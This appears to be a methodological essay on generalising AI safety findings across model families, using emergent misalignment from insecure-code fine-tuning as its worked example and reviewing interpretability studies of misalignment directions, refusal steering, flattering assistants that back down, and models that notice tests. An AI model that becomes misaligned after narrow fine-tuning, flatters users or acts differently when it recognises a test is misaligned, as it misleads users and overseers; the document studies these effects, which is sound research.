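Studies of several AI models often end with a count, such as "the effect appeared in 9 of 12". Such a count can be uninformative because it depends on the criterion for an effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code, the effect is above zero in nine of the 12 open-weight models if we average each model's runs across random seeds. But it reaches one point out of 10 in only four models and is significant with both seeds in only two.

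Counting significant results is especially misleading when the tests are small. Suppose all 12 models have the same real effect and each test has a 40% chance of detecting it. About five tests will detect it, and a reader may conclude that most models don't have the effect. With 100 models, about 40 tests will detect it, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Counting directions instead of significant results avoids this problem, but an even split between directions is ambiguous. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 126 programming agents, each a language model combined with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. In 47 of them, runs with fewer errors solved more tasks, and in 48 they solved fewer. The average effect was close to zero, which hid this split. But chance would also produce an even split if errors made no difference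 in any agent. To distinguish opposing effects from no effect, we need to know how much the effect varies between agents beyond what noise would produce.

### Separating families, models and noise

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that divides the variation in a set of results among several levels. For a cross-model study, it can be written as

observed effect = μ + f + m + e

Here μ is the average across families, f is how far one family's average lies from μ, m is how far one AI model lies from its family's average, and e is noise from the limited number of prompts and the random seed. The variances of f, m and e each matter for a different decision.

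If the family variance is large, the researcher needs to test more families, and if the model variance is large, one model cannot represent its family. More prompts and seeds reduce the noise but do not reduce either variance. Some studies add further levels. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), for example, nests each variant of a model (reasoning on or off) within that model, and each model within its family.

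The hierarchical model also improves the estimate for each family. A researcher could take a family's average at face value, or ignore families and use the overall average for all of them. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The weight on the family's own average is

family variance / (family variance + within-family variance / n)

where n is the number of models tested in the family and the within-family variance includes noise. A family with many consistent members keeps nearly its own average, while a family with one erratic member moves much closer to the rest.

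All this assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the researcher has no reason to expect a larger effect in one particular family than in another. If one developer trains against the behaviour and the others don't, the assumption fails unless the analysis accounts for that difference.

### What meta-analysis adds

Medical researchers have long used the same approach to combine clinical trials. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each trial has its own true effect, and the analyst estimates the average and spread of those effects. In a cross-model study, each AI model takes the place of a trial. A three-level version allows for trials that come in groups. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pooled 20 studies of software that detects sentiment in text, many of which reported several results. It attributed about 71%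 of the variation to differences between studies and 29% to differences within them. The same method would suit a cross-model ensemble, with model families in place of studies and models in place of results.

Meta-analysts weight each result by 1/(s² + τ²), where s² is the result's noise variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. When τ² is small, precise results dominate the average. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that the weights become more equal as τ² grows. If the true effect varies a lot between AI models, one model should not dominate the average just because it was tested on 100,000 prompts.

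The usual measure of disagreement is I², the share of the variation that noise cannot explain:

I² = 1 − (K − 1)/Q

K is the number of results. Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each divided by that result's noise variance. If all the true effects were equal, Q would be about K − 1 and I² would be about zero.

In Ma and colleagues' study, I² was 69% for the error rate, so the agents differed by more than chance. Because the average effect was near zero, some effects must have pointed in opposite directions. I² was even higher for run length, at 91%, but shorter runs went with success in 111 of 119 agents and with failure in only four. The effect of run length varied far more in size than in direction, which cannot be seen from I² alone.

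I² also depends on how much each model is tested. If the true effects and the noise both have a variance of 1, I² is 50%. Using four times as many prompts could reduce the noise variance to 0.25, which would raise I² to 80% even though the models differed no more than before. Studies should therefore report τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, which is in the same units as the effect.

### The average and the next model

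A confidence interval for the average shows how precisely a study has estimated μ. A prediction interval gives the range in which the result for one new model should fall. In the simplest case, with n independent results that have standard deviation SD, the two intervals are

average: mean ± t × SD × √(1/n)

next result: mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t is about 2 in large samples and larger in small ones. With enough results, the first interval shrinks towards a point, but the second never gets narrower than about two standard deviations on each side, because new models still differ from one another.

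An effect can therefore have the same direction in every group tested and still reverse in another. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) correlated measures from a speech model with the severity of a speech disorder in eight collections of recordings. The correlations were negative in all eight. But for two measures, the prediction interval included positive values, so the correlation could be positive in a ninth collection.

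Even these wider intervals can be too narrow. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compared four ways of predicting a new study's result from earlier ones. The forecasts became less accurate as the true effects varied more, and with all four methods, one type of 95% interval contained the new result less than 95% of the time.

### Twelve models from four families

The table below gives the effect of insecure code in each of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models. Positive numbers again mean more misalignment than after secure code. Each figure is the average of the two seeds, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which has only one.

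| Family | Effect in each model | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.74, 1.82 | 2.78 |
| Qwen | 1.12, 0.67, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama | 1.53, 0.20, 0.07, −0.02 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.23, −0.97 | −0.37 |

The effects in the 12 models have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.21. If we first treat the models as independent, the standard error of the mean is 1.21/√12, or 0.35. The critical t value for 12 results is 2.20, so the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 1.49. A researcher might reasonably report that the average effect is probably positive but narrowly misses significance.

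Now suppose we treat the four families as the independent units. The mean of their averages is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 1.35, so the standard error is 1.35/√4, or 0.68. With only four results, the critical value of t rises to 3.18, and the interval runs from −1.31 to 2.99. This interval is almost three times as wide as the first and no longer provides much evidence about whether the average effect is positive.

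| What we want to know | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, if all 12 are independent | 0.72 | −0.05 to 1.49 |
| One new model, if all 12 are independent | 0.72 | −2.06 to 3.50 |
| Average family | 0.84 | −1.31 to 2.99 |
| Average of a fifth family | 0.84 | −3.97 to 5.65 |
| Another Qwen model | 0.51 | −1.50 to 2.52 |

The interval for a fifth family covers almost every plausible result, and the interval for a single model from that family is slightly wider, about −4.2 to 5.9. For the last row, we assume that models vary equally within every family. We can say considerably more about another Qwen model than about a model from a new developer, but we still can't say whether insecure code would make it misaligned.

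The lower ends of these intervals are partly an artefact, because the calculation assumes a symmetrical bell curve but the scale stops at 10. GPT-4o scored about 9 after training on secure code, so insecure code could not have raised its score by more than about one point. A better analysis would account for the scale's limits.

The published results also let us estimate the three variances:

- between families: about 1.60, a standard deviation of 1.3 points
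- between models in a family: about 0.46, or 0.7 points
- between runs of one model: about 0.28, or 0.5 points

Most of the variation is between families, so the 12 models provide about as much information as four or five independent ones. For the same reason, we lose little by weighting the families equally. The standard weights would give a family of four models only about 9% more weight than a family of two. Partial pooling moves DeepSeek's average from 2.78 to 2.47, but Qwen's only from 0.51 to 0.54, because Qwen has more models and its average was already close to the overall mean.

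The noise may not be independent across models either. Of the 11 models that had two runs, eight showed a larger effect with the second seed, and the average increase across all 11 was 0.47 points. If each seed fixed something common to every model, such as the order of the training examples, part of the noise shifted all the models' results in the same direction. Averaging over more seeds would reduce this shared noise, but averaging over more models would not.

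### Family or size?

DeepSeek's average is far above the others, but its two models are also by far the largest, with 671 billion parameters each. The next-largest model has 235 billion. No statistical method can fully separate the effect of model family from the effect of size with these data, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two may be confounded.

Comparisons within the other three families help a little because size varies while the developer stays the same. In all three, the larger models had larger effects on average. Pooling these comparisons gives an increase of 0.74 points for each tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 1.73. If the same trend continued up to DeepSeek's size, it would explain about 1.0 of the 2.6 points that separate DeepSeek from the average of the other families. Given the interval, size could explain anything from none of the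 gap to most of it. Testing a small DeepSeek model, or a very large model from another developer, would narrow this range more than testing ten more mid-sized Llama models.

### Related societies and related species

Anthropologists faced the problem of related cases in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in more than 300 societies. He argued that when two customs often occurred together, one tended to give rise to the other. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent. If neighbours had copied a pair of customs from one another, or inherited both from common ancestors, the pair might have arisen only once. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. One remedy is to sample societies that are far apart in history and geography, much as a researcher might test one AI model from each family.

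That remedy discards data, and in 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a way to keep it. He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, each group descended from a different ancestor. If one ancestor happened to have both a larger body and a larger brain, a graph of all 40 species would show a strong correlation between body size and brain size. But that correlation could come entirely from the single split between the two groups.

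Felsenstein's solution was to compare relatives with each other. A biologist records how much two sister species differ in each trait, then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor, compares that with its own nearest relative, and so on down to the root. The biologist divides each difference by the square root of the length of the branches between the two, since lineages that separated long ago have had more time to diverge. A tree of 40 species yields 39 differences, which are independent if the traits drifted at random along the branches.

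The simplest comparison is between AI models that share a base. In Schreiber and Goldstein's list of 12 models, post-training appears to reduce the effect when all the models are pooled, but not when related models are compared. The models' names suggest that four are base models, which have had no post-training. Their average effect is 1.02, compared with 0.57 for the eight post-trained models. In the three closest pairs, the post-trained model's effect minus the base model's is +1.93 for DeepSeek-V3.1, −0.41 for Qwen3-30B and +0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, an average of +0.55. If we also pair Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B, its probable base, the average falls to 0.03. Four pairs are too few to show that post-training makes no difference.

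Linguists have moved from family averages to trees for similar reasons. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that giving each language family its own term captures only part of the dependence between languages, because it ignores structure within the family. A single term for Qwen likewise treats a base model and its post-trained version as no more closely related than two Qwen models of different sizes.

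Wu and colleagues' tree of language models, built from the models' answers, could supply the missing structure. Its branch lengths suggest that the Qwen and Gemma families have changed faster than Llama. However, the assumption of random drift fits AI models poorly. A developer can deliberately remove a behaviour in one round of post-training, so two models that are close together on the tree may differ completely in the trait under study.

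### Error bars in AI evaluation

Most statistical work on AI evaluations generalises from the questions tested to other questions. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses clustered standard errors to allow for the similarity of answers within a group. On one reading test, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

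We can apply the same formula with AI models in place of questions and families as the groups, but it works badly with so few groups. For the 12 models above, it gives a standard error of 0.42, hardly more than the 0.35 we obtained by ignoring families. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from −0.10 to 1.54. A researcher could report this interval as "corrected for families" and still be far too confident.

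NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Cross-model studies need to distinguish in the same way between the models tested and the wider population of models. The average effect across 12 tested models may be well established while the average across the models that developers might build remains very uncertain.

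Some advice for comparing models can mislead researchers who want to generalize to untested models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question, partly because the conclusion then rests on many questions rather than a few models. This is a good way to find out which of two models is better, but it provides no evidence about a third.

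The UK AI Security Institute has published software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two accuracies. A family with many released models can dominate a simple average in the same way.

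Luettgau and colleagues mention model families as another possible source of variation, but this example pools over subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the software to compare methods on little data. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates made by resampling whole groups.

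*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a cross-model study needs. The researchers tested whether larger open-weight models have a smaller accuracy gap between English and other languages. Their analysis allowed both average accuracy and the effect of model size to differ between model families. Larger models were more accurate overall. The gap seemed to narrow slightly with size, but the interval for this trend included zero.

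### Leaving out one family at a time

A simple check is to repeat the analysis without each family in turn. The results for insecure code change a great deal:

| Family left out | Average of the other three | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | −1.02 to 1.41 |
| Qwen | 0.95 | −3.11 to 5.01 |
| Llama | 0.97 | −3.06 to 5.01 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.24 | −2.05 to 4.54 |

Without DeepSeek, the average effect falls by about three quarters, so the average mostly reflects DeepSeek's results. This does not mean that those results are wrong or that we should drop them.

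The same exercise can test the prediction interval. Based on Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS alone, a new family's average should lie between −2.24 and 2.63. DeepSeek's average is 2.78, just above that range. Leaving out one model at a time would be a weaker test, because the analysis would usually still include a closely related model. Neither test can correct for the absence of models that nobody could study.

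### When there are few families

In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher gives each unknown quantity a prior, the range of values they consider plausible before seeing the data. The prior for the spread between model families can determine much of the answer when there are only four families, but data from many families soon outweigh it.

We can see this by trying three priors on the insecure-code results. Each assigns a 95% probability to the standard deviation between families being below a certain limit.

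| Limit in the prior (points) | 95% prediction interval for a fifth family's average |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 to 3.1 |
| 2 | −2.3 to 3.9 |
| 4 | −3.3 to 5.0 |

None of these limits is absurd, and we cannot use the data to choose between them. A study with few families should therefore show its prediction interval under several priors. Earlier results on similar behaviour would be a better basis for a prior than the researcher's intuition.

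A prior that looks harmless in one analysis can distort another. Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between subjects a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, but their two subjects differed by about 1.8. Because they had thousands of questions, the prior hardly affected the estimate for either subject. But a forecast for a third subject would depend on the estimated spread, which the prior pulls strongly towards zero. Someone who reused those settings with four model families could get a prediction interval that was narrow mostly because of the prior.

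*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats six language models as a sample from a wider population. It attributes about 36% of the variation in one kind of hallucination to differences between the models, but acknowledges that an estimate of this variance from only six models is very imprecise.

### Explanations chosen after the results

When an effect varies across models, researchers look for a moderator, a feature of the models that explains the variation. With a dozen models and a long list of candidates, some feature will usually seem to explain it by chance. If none of ten independent features matters, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a significance test at the 5% level.

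Features with many categories fit even more easily by chance. Ma and colleagues measured how much of the variation between agents their 43 frameworks could explain, then repeated the analysis with the framework labels shuffled at random. The shuffled labels explained 33% on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of 20. The real labels explained at least 34% for each of 13 measures of behaviour, but only seven of these results were above the range that shuffled labels usually produced. The clearest result was for the length of a run, where the real labels explained 64%. This figure stayed between 53% and 80% when the researchers left out one framework at a time.

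If a moderator differs only between model families, a study can test it only by comparing families, however many models or prompts it includes. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes the same limit in a comparison of three languages. Three languages provide roughly one independent piece of information for testing a trend, but the standard analysis also counts the many people studied in each language and so overstates confidence. A claim that developers who publish their data produce safer models would have the same weakness if it rested on four developers.

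Whether a variable appears to be a moderator can also depend on the choice of outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores had larger drops in score after training on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But the initial score hardly predicted the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (correlation −0.15). They suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

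Researchers should therefore name one or two moderators before running the tests and describe any others as exploratory. Model size would have been a natural choice for emergent misalignment, since there were hints in earlier studies that it mattered. Confirming an exploratory moderator requires a new set of models, preferably from families not in the first set.

### Reporting disagreement as a finding

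A wide spread between models may be more useful to know than the average. *DEPART* (2026) looked at how finely language models split words into tokens, and whether finer splitting hurts performance in some languages. The pooled effect was near zero because the effects in different models ran in opposite directions. The average alone would have misled someone choosing a model for a particular language.

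Models can differ substantially in their average results even when differences between them account for a small share of the variance. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's judgements, and attributed only 2.6% of the variation to differences between its 12 models. About 91% was between answers to the same item from the same model. The 2.6% share is low partly because single answers are so noisy, so it is weak evidence of how close the models' average biases were. The paper's author declined to extrapolate to model families outside the test.

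For insecure code, a useful report would give both the average family effect of 0.84 and the spread between families of about 1.3 points. Results from the other families can't be used to predict how fine-tuning on code will affect a model from a fifth family, so anyone planning to do this should test that model directly. The studies of agents support more specific advice. Shorter runs are a good sign in almost every agent, although a length limit that suits one may be wrong for another. The meaning of the error rate varies between agents, so each team has to find out what it means for its own.

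## Finding out why the models agree

A pooled average describes how a result varies among models, but not what produces it. Researchers who know the cause can work out which changes should make the result disappear and which should make no difference. An ecologist who knows Räz's proof about predators and prey, for example, knows to check whether a new prey species' growth per head rises with its numbers.

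Suppose ten assistants of the same size and architecture, all trained on people's ratings, back down when users object. These results fit two explanations, since either the ratings or the architecture could be the cause. To separate them, researchers could test an assistant of the same size and architecture that was trained only on problems with checkable solutions. It should back down if the architecture is the cause, but not if the ratings are.

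Researchers look for causes in four main ways:

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare representations | Give several models the same inputs and compare their internal activity | The models group the inputs in similar ways | The similarity may have nothing to do with the behaviour |
| Transfer an intervention | Find a change that works inside one model, translate it and apply it inside another | The two models have corresponding mechanisms | Any disturbance of that size might have the same effect |
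| Remove the suspected cause | Replace or switch off part of a model and repeat the test | The behaviour depends on that part | Damage can look like a cure, and other parts may take over |
| Train matched models | Change one factor in training and keep the rest | That factor matters in models of this kind | The models are usually small |

### From shared features to shared representations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations or representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit as a part of the network that performs a specific function. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who worked mainly on image networks, proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so,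 researchers could work out a mechanism in one network and expect to find it in others.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from text and another from images. Their evidence was that better language models had representations more like those of vision models.

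*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores the overall resemblance between two sets of representations from 0 to 1. When the number of inputs is limited, the score rises with the number of dimensions, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models because more layers give more chances of a high score.

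To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took a high score from these shuffled comparisons as a threshold and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with any negative result set to 0. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

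Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A second measure finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in both models and calculates the fraction they share, which by chance would be 10/1,023, or about 1%. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on how far apart they are.

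You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because CKA covers the whole set of items and also depends on numerical similarities. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match.

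### Similar representations, different answers

Even a well-measured similarity may not explain a behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families. Pairs of models had more similar representations on average when they gave different answers (CKA of 0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Except in mathematics, representations were also more similar on problems most models failed than on those most solved. In another comparison, randomly initialised networks scored 0.864 against one another, while trained ones scored 0.612.

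The absolute levels of these scores mean little, because the scores are uncalibrated and the models' representations have thousands of dimensions. The contrast between hard and easy problems is more credible, because the two groups were similar in size and the nearest-neighbour measure showed the same pattern.

Usama and Chang also looked for a signal of whether a model would answer correctly. A detector trained on one model's activations was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the signal changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions, which they take as evidence that models share this information without using it. But the detector beat guessing by only about three points, so it may have missed a signal that the models do use.

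### Models that never read the same text

Shared pretraining text is an obvious explanation for similar representations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using models each trained on a single language. An English model and a German model both learn to predict the next token, but from different text. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training data.

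Zhou and colleagues first gave the models translations of the same sentences. Across 36 pairs of languages, CKA averaged 0.78 for one set of sentences, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the translations. These models had 125 million parameters each and shared a design. Five larger models, with about a billion parameters each and mostly from different research groups, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled translations.

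They then looked for a rotation to turn one model's representations into another's. After fitting it on translated sentences, they picked the right translation of a new sentence from about 1,000 candidates 88.7% of the time. Without the rotation, they did so 0.2% of the time.

The third test was causal. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a sentence about one country's capital and the German model a sentence about another's. They took the English model's activations at the country's name, rotated them and put them into the German model in place of its own. In 85% of cases, this made the first country's capital a more likely answer. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random ones in about half. Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the results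 to choose the layer at which to start the replacement. A success also meant only that the answer became more likely, not that it became the most likely one.

Two models can therefore develop corresponding representations without reading the same text, which weakens the shared-data explanation for this kind of similarity. The training objective still may not be the cause, because all the models are transformers and their texts describe the same world. Models trained on related languages were also more similar. A finding about how models represent countries may well extend to a new developer's model, but a habit of flattering users could still come from particular example conversations.

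### Carrying a direction into another model

If two models have corresponding mechanisms, an intervention that works in one should work in the other after translation. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) started from a Gemma model whose features already had labels, such as "chess-related terminology and figures". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many parts, each tending to respond to one topic. The researchers learned a translation between Gemma and another model by giving both the same text.

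They used it to steer GPT-2, a Qwen model and a Llama model towards ten concepts by adding the translated directions to the models' activations. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this closed about 24% of the gap between the model's usual rate of mentioning the concept and 100%. Random directions closed less than 2%. Steering several layers of the Llama model at once closed 85% of the gap.

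The translation method mattered a great deal. Puri and colleagues tried to find 454 known features in the Llama model, scoring each search from 0 to 1 by how high the right feature ranked. Translating with a rotation scored 0.97, while ordinary linear regression scored 0.03, close to chance. A team that tried only regression might have concluded that the two models had little in common.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a larger test on 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their interventions was a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They carried the direction from each model to every suitable target and calculated

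recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − usual refusals) / (refusals with the target's own direction − usual refusals)

Recovery is 50% if a model normally refuses no harmless requests, its own direction makes it refuse 80% of them, and a carried direction makes it refuse 40%.

The result depended on the prompts used to learn the translation. Ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%, while school mathematics problems alone gave 2%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. Control directions recovered at most 1%. With the extra requests, it made no difference whether the two models came from the same family, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter one.

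Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a proof. Suppose that one model's activations on the prompts are a linear function of the other's, apart from noise. Let c measure how well the prompts cover the direction, from 0 to 1, and let θ be the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's own. Then

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. Ordinary questions covered the refusal direction with an average c of 0.88, which limits the angle to about 28 degrees if κ is 1. With harmful and harmless requests added, c was 0.995 and the limit falls to about 6 degrees.

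The 102% figure is less surprising given that a translation learned from harmful and harmless requests already contains information about how the target model represents each kind. It can therefore nearly reconstruct the target's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could build the direction in the target from the same prompts. The 54% from ordinary questions is in some ways better evidence of a common mechanism, because those questions don't supply the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

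The study also left out targets whose own refusal direction did not work, since there was no effect to recover. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with and served only as a source. The recovery figures therefore apply only to models that already have a working refusal direction, and they don't measure how common such models are.

### What happens inside misaligned models

Behavioural tests could not show whether emergent misalignment has the same internal cause in every model. As a first step, Anna Soligo and colleagues in 2025 compared activations on aligned and misaligned answers in several fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and used the average difference in each model as its misalignment direction. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Removing one model's direction also reduced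 misalignment in others.

Li and colleagues, who had shown that rewriting bad advice as code weakens emergent misalignment, repeated the comparison with more varied training data. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about −0.04, so they were unrelated even though both fine-tuned models came from the same base model.

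They then removed directions from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A researcher who counted both fine-tuned models as examples of one phenomenon would probably have been wrong about the mechanism, even though the behaviour was the same.

Li and colleagues propose a different common cause. They suggest that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activations were from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers can therefore use this distance to predict where the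 effect should fade. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on a general evil persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a version of the persona explanation. It identifies the relevant directions before fine-tuning, then tests the effects of removing and adding them, each time with a matched random control. Identifying them before fine-tuning matters because a direction found only in a misaligned model could be a by-product of the misalignment. The two explanations may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen an existing persona mainly on questions that resemble the training data.

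The evidence across model families is weaker. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code. Syed then counted how often they answered ordinary questions with unrequested code, a narrower symptom than hostile or deceptive answers. Subtracting a model's own direction removed the unrequested code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers. In three of the families, random directions changed at most two answers, but the result for Gemma was less clear.

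Directions translated from another family also seemed to work in six of the 12 pairings, removing the unwanted code from between 13 and 46 answers. But in all six, at least one control direction had at least half as much effect. Syed suggests that the target models were sensitive to any disturbance in that part of their activations. Without the controls, the experiment would have looked like good evidence for a mechanism shared by all four families. Armstrong and colleagues' success with refusal doesn't overturn this result, because they studied a different behaviour in different models.

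Haseeb and Tahir looked for components, rather than directions, that their three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B shared. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, by how much each head pushed the model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

To find out whether the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs the original model would have produced. As a comparison, they did the same for random heads from the same layers.

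| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads clearly contribute, but over half of the misalignment from medical advice remains without them.

A head could still do different jobs in different copies. Haseeb and Tahir therefore moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another and measured how strongly the receiving copy favoured fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. The transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving copy's own heads, so the heads' roles are at least partly interchangeable. However, both tests used only nine prompts. The three copies also started from the same weights, which may be why they share these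 heads. A Llama model trained on the same advice might become misaligned in another way.

### Changing one factor in training

Interventions inside a finished model can identify the parts that produce a behaviour, but researchers need controlled training runs to find out what in training put those parts there. Syed fine-tuned a Qwen model on secure code with the same settings used earlier for insecure code. The method that had separated the activations of the original and insecure-code models with 99.6% accuracy did no better than chance with the secure-code model. The direction that separated the activations therefore came from the insecure content, not from fine-tuning as such.

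A single comparison can mislead when either of two causes is enough. Suppose a team suspects that assistants back down because of training on people's ratings, or because of example conversations in which the assistant gives in. It trains a small model in all four combinations and gets these invented rates of backing down:

| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the conversations | 8% | 31% |
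| With the conversations | 29% | 34% |

Adding ratings to a recipe with neither factor raises the rate from 8% to 31%, but removing them from the full recipe only lowers it from 34% to 29%. A team that ran only the second test might dismiss ratings as a minor cause. Either factor is enough to produce most of the effect, so a developer who drops one and keeps the other should expect little improvement. The same problem arises inside a model if a second group of heads can take over when researchers disable the first. It helps to test the effect of adding a suspected cause as well as removing it.

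### Causes in small and large models

The mechanistic evidence on emergent misalignment comes mostly from fairly small models. Haseeb and Tahir's model has 3 billion parameters, Syed's have 1 to 3 billion, and the largest in Li and colleagues' study has 32 billion. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code had a consistent effect only in open-weight models with at least 235 billion parameters. The mechanism could be different in models that large, which none of the three mechanistic studies examined.

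Armstrong and colleagues' results are more encouraging for refusal, since the direction carried over between models of very different sizes. Adding it halfway through the network worked for nine of the ten targets. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, this had no effect at any strength they tried, and they had to add it three-quarters of the way through. A team that checked only the halfway point would have wrongly concluded that this model had no such mechanism.

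Outsiders can't inspect the activations of a closed model, but they may still be able to test what a proposed cause predicts. If Li and colleagues are right, fine-tuning a large closed model on bad advice should harm its answers to ordinary questions less when the advice appears inside Python functions. Anyone with access to the developer's fine-tuning service could try both versions, provided the developer allows training on harmful data. If both versions did equal harm after the model had learned them equally well, the explanation from the smaller models would probably not apply to that model.

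## From the tested models to future ones

A developer's next model may be far larger than any tested so far, and the developer may train it using unpublished methods. How far we can generalize a finding depends on whether the new model's features fall within the range that the tested models cover. Generalizing to a model within that range is interpolation, and going beyond it is extrapolation.

Scale is the easiest feature to measure, but at least four others matter.

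| Feature | A target inside the range | A target outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 30 billion parameters, when the ensemble runs from 3 to 70 billion | 2 trillion parameters |
| Architecture | A hybrid, when the ensemble has transformers and hybrids | A system that stores what it learns in a separate memory |
| Training method | A familiar mix of people's ratings and checkable problems | Months of learning on the job after release |
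| Capability | Completes tasks that some tested models also complete | Completes tasks that no tested model can |
| Ability to recognise a test | Notices tests about as often as the tested models do | Notices nearly every test |

A model can be inside the tested range for one feature and outside it for another. Applying the finding to a small model with a new architecture is an extrapolation, even if the ensemble contains hundreds of models of its size.

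### Inside each range but outside the combinations

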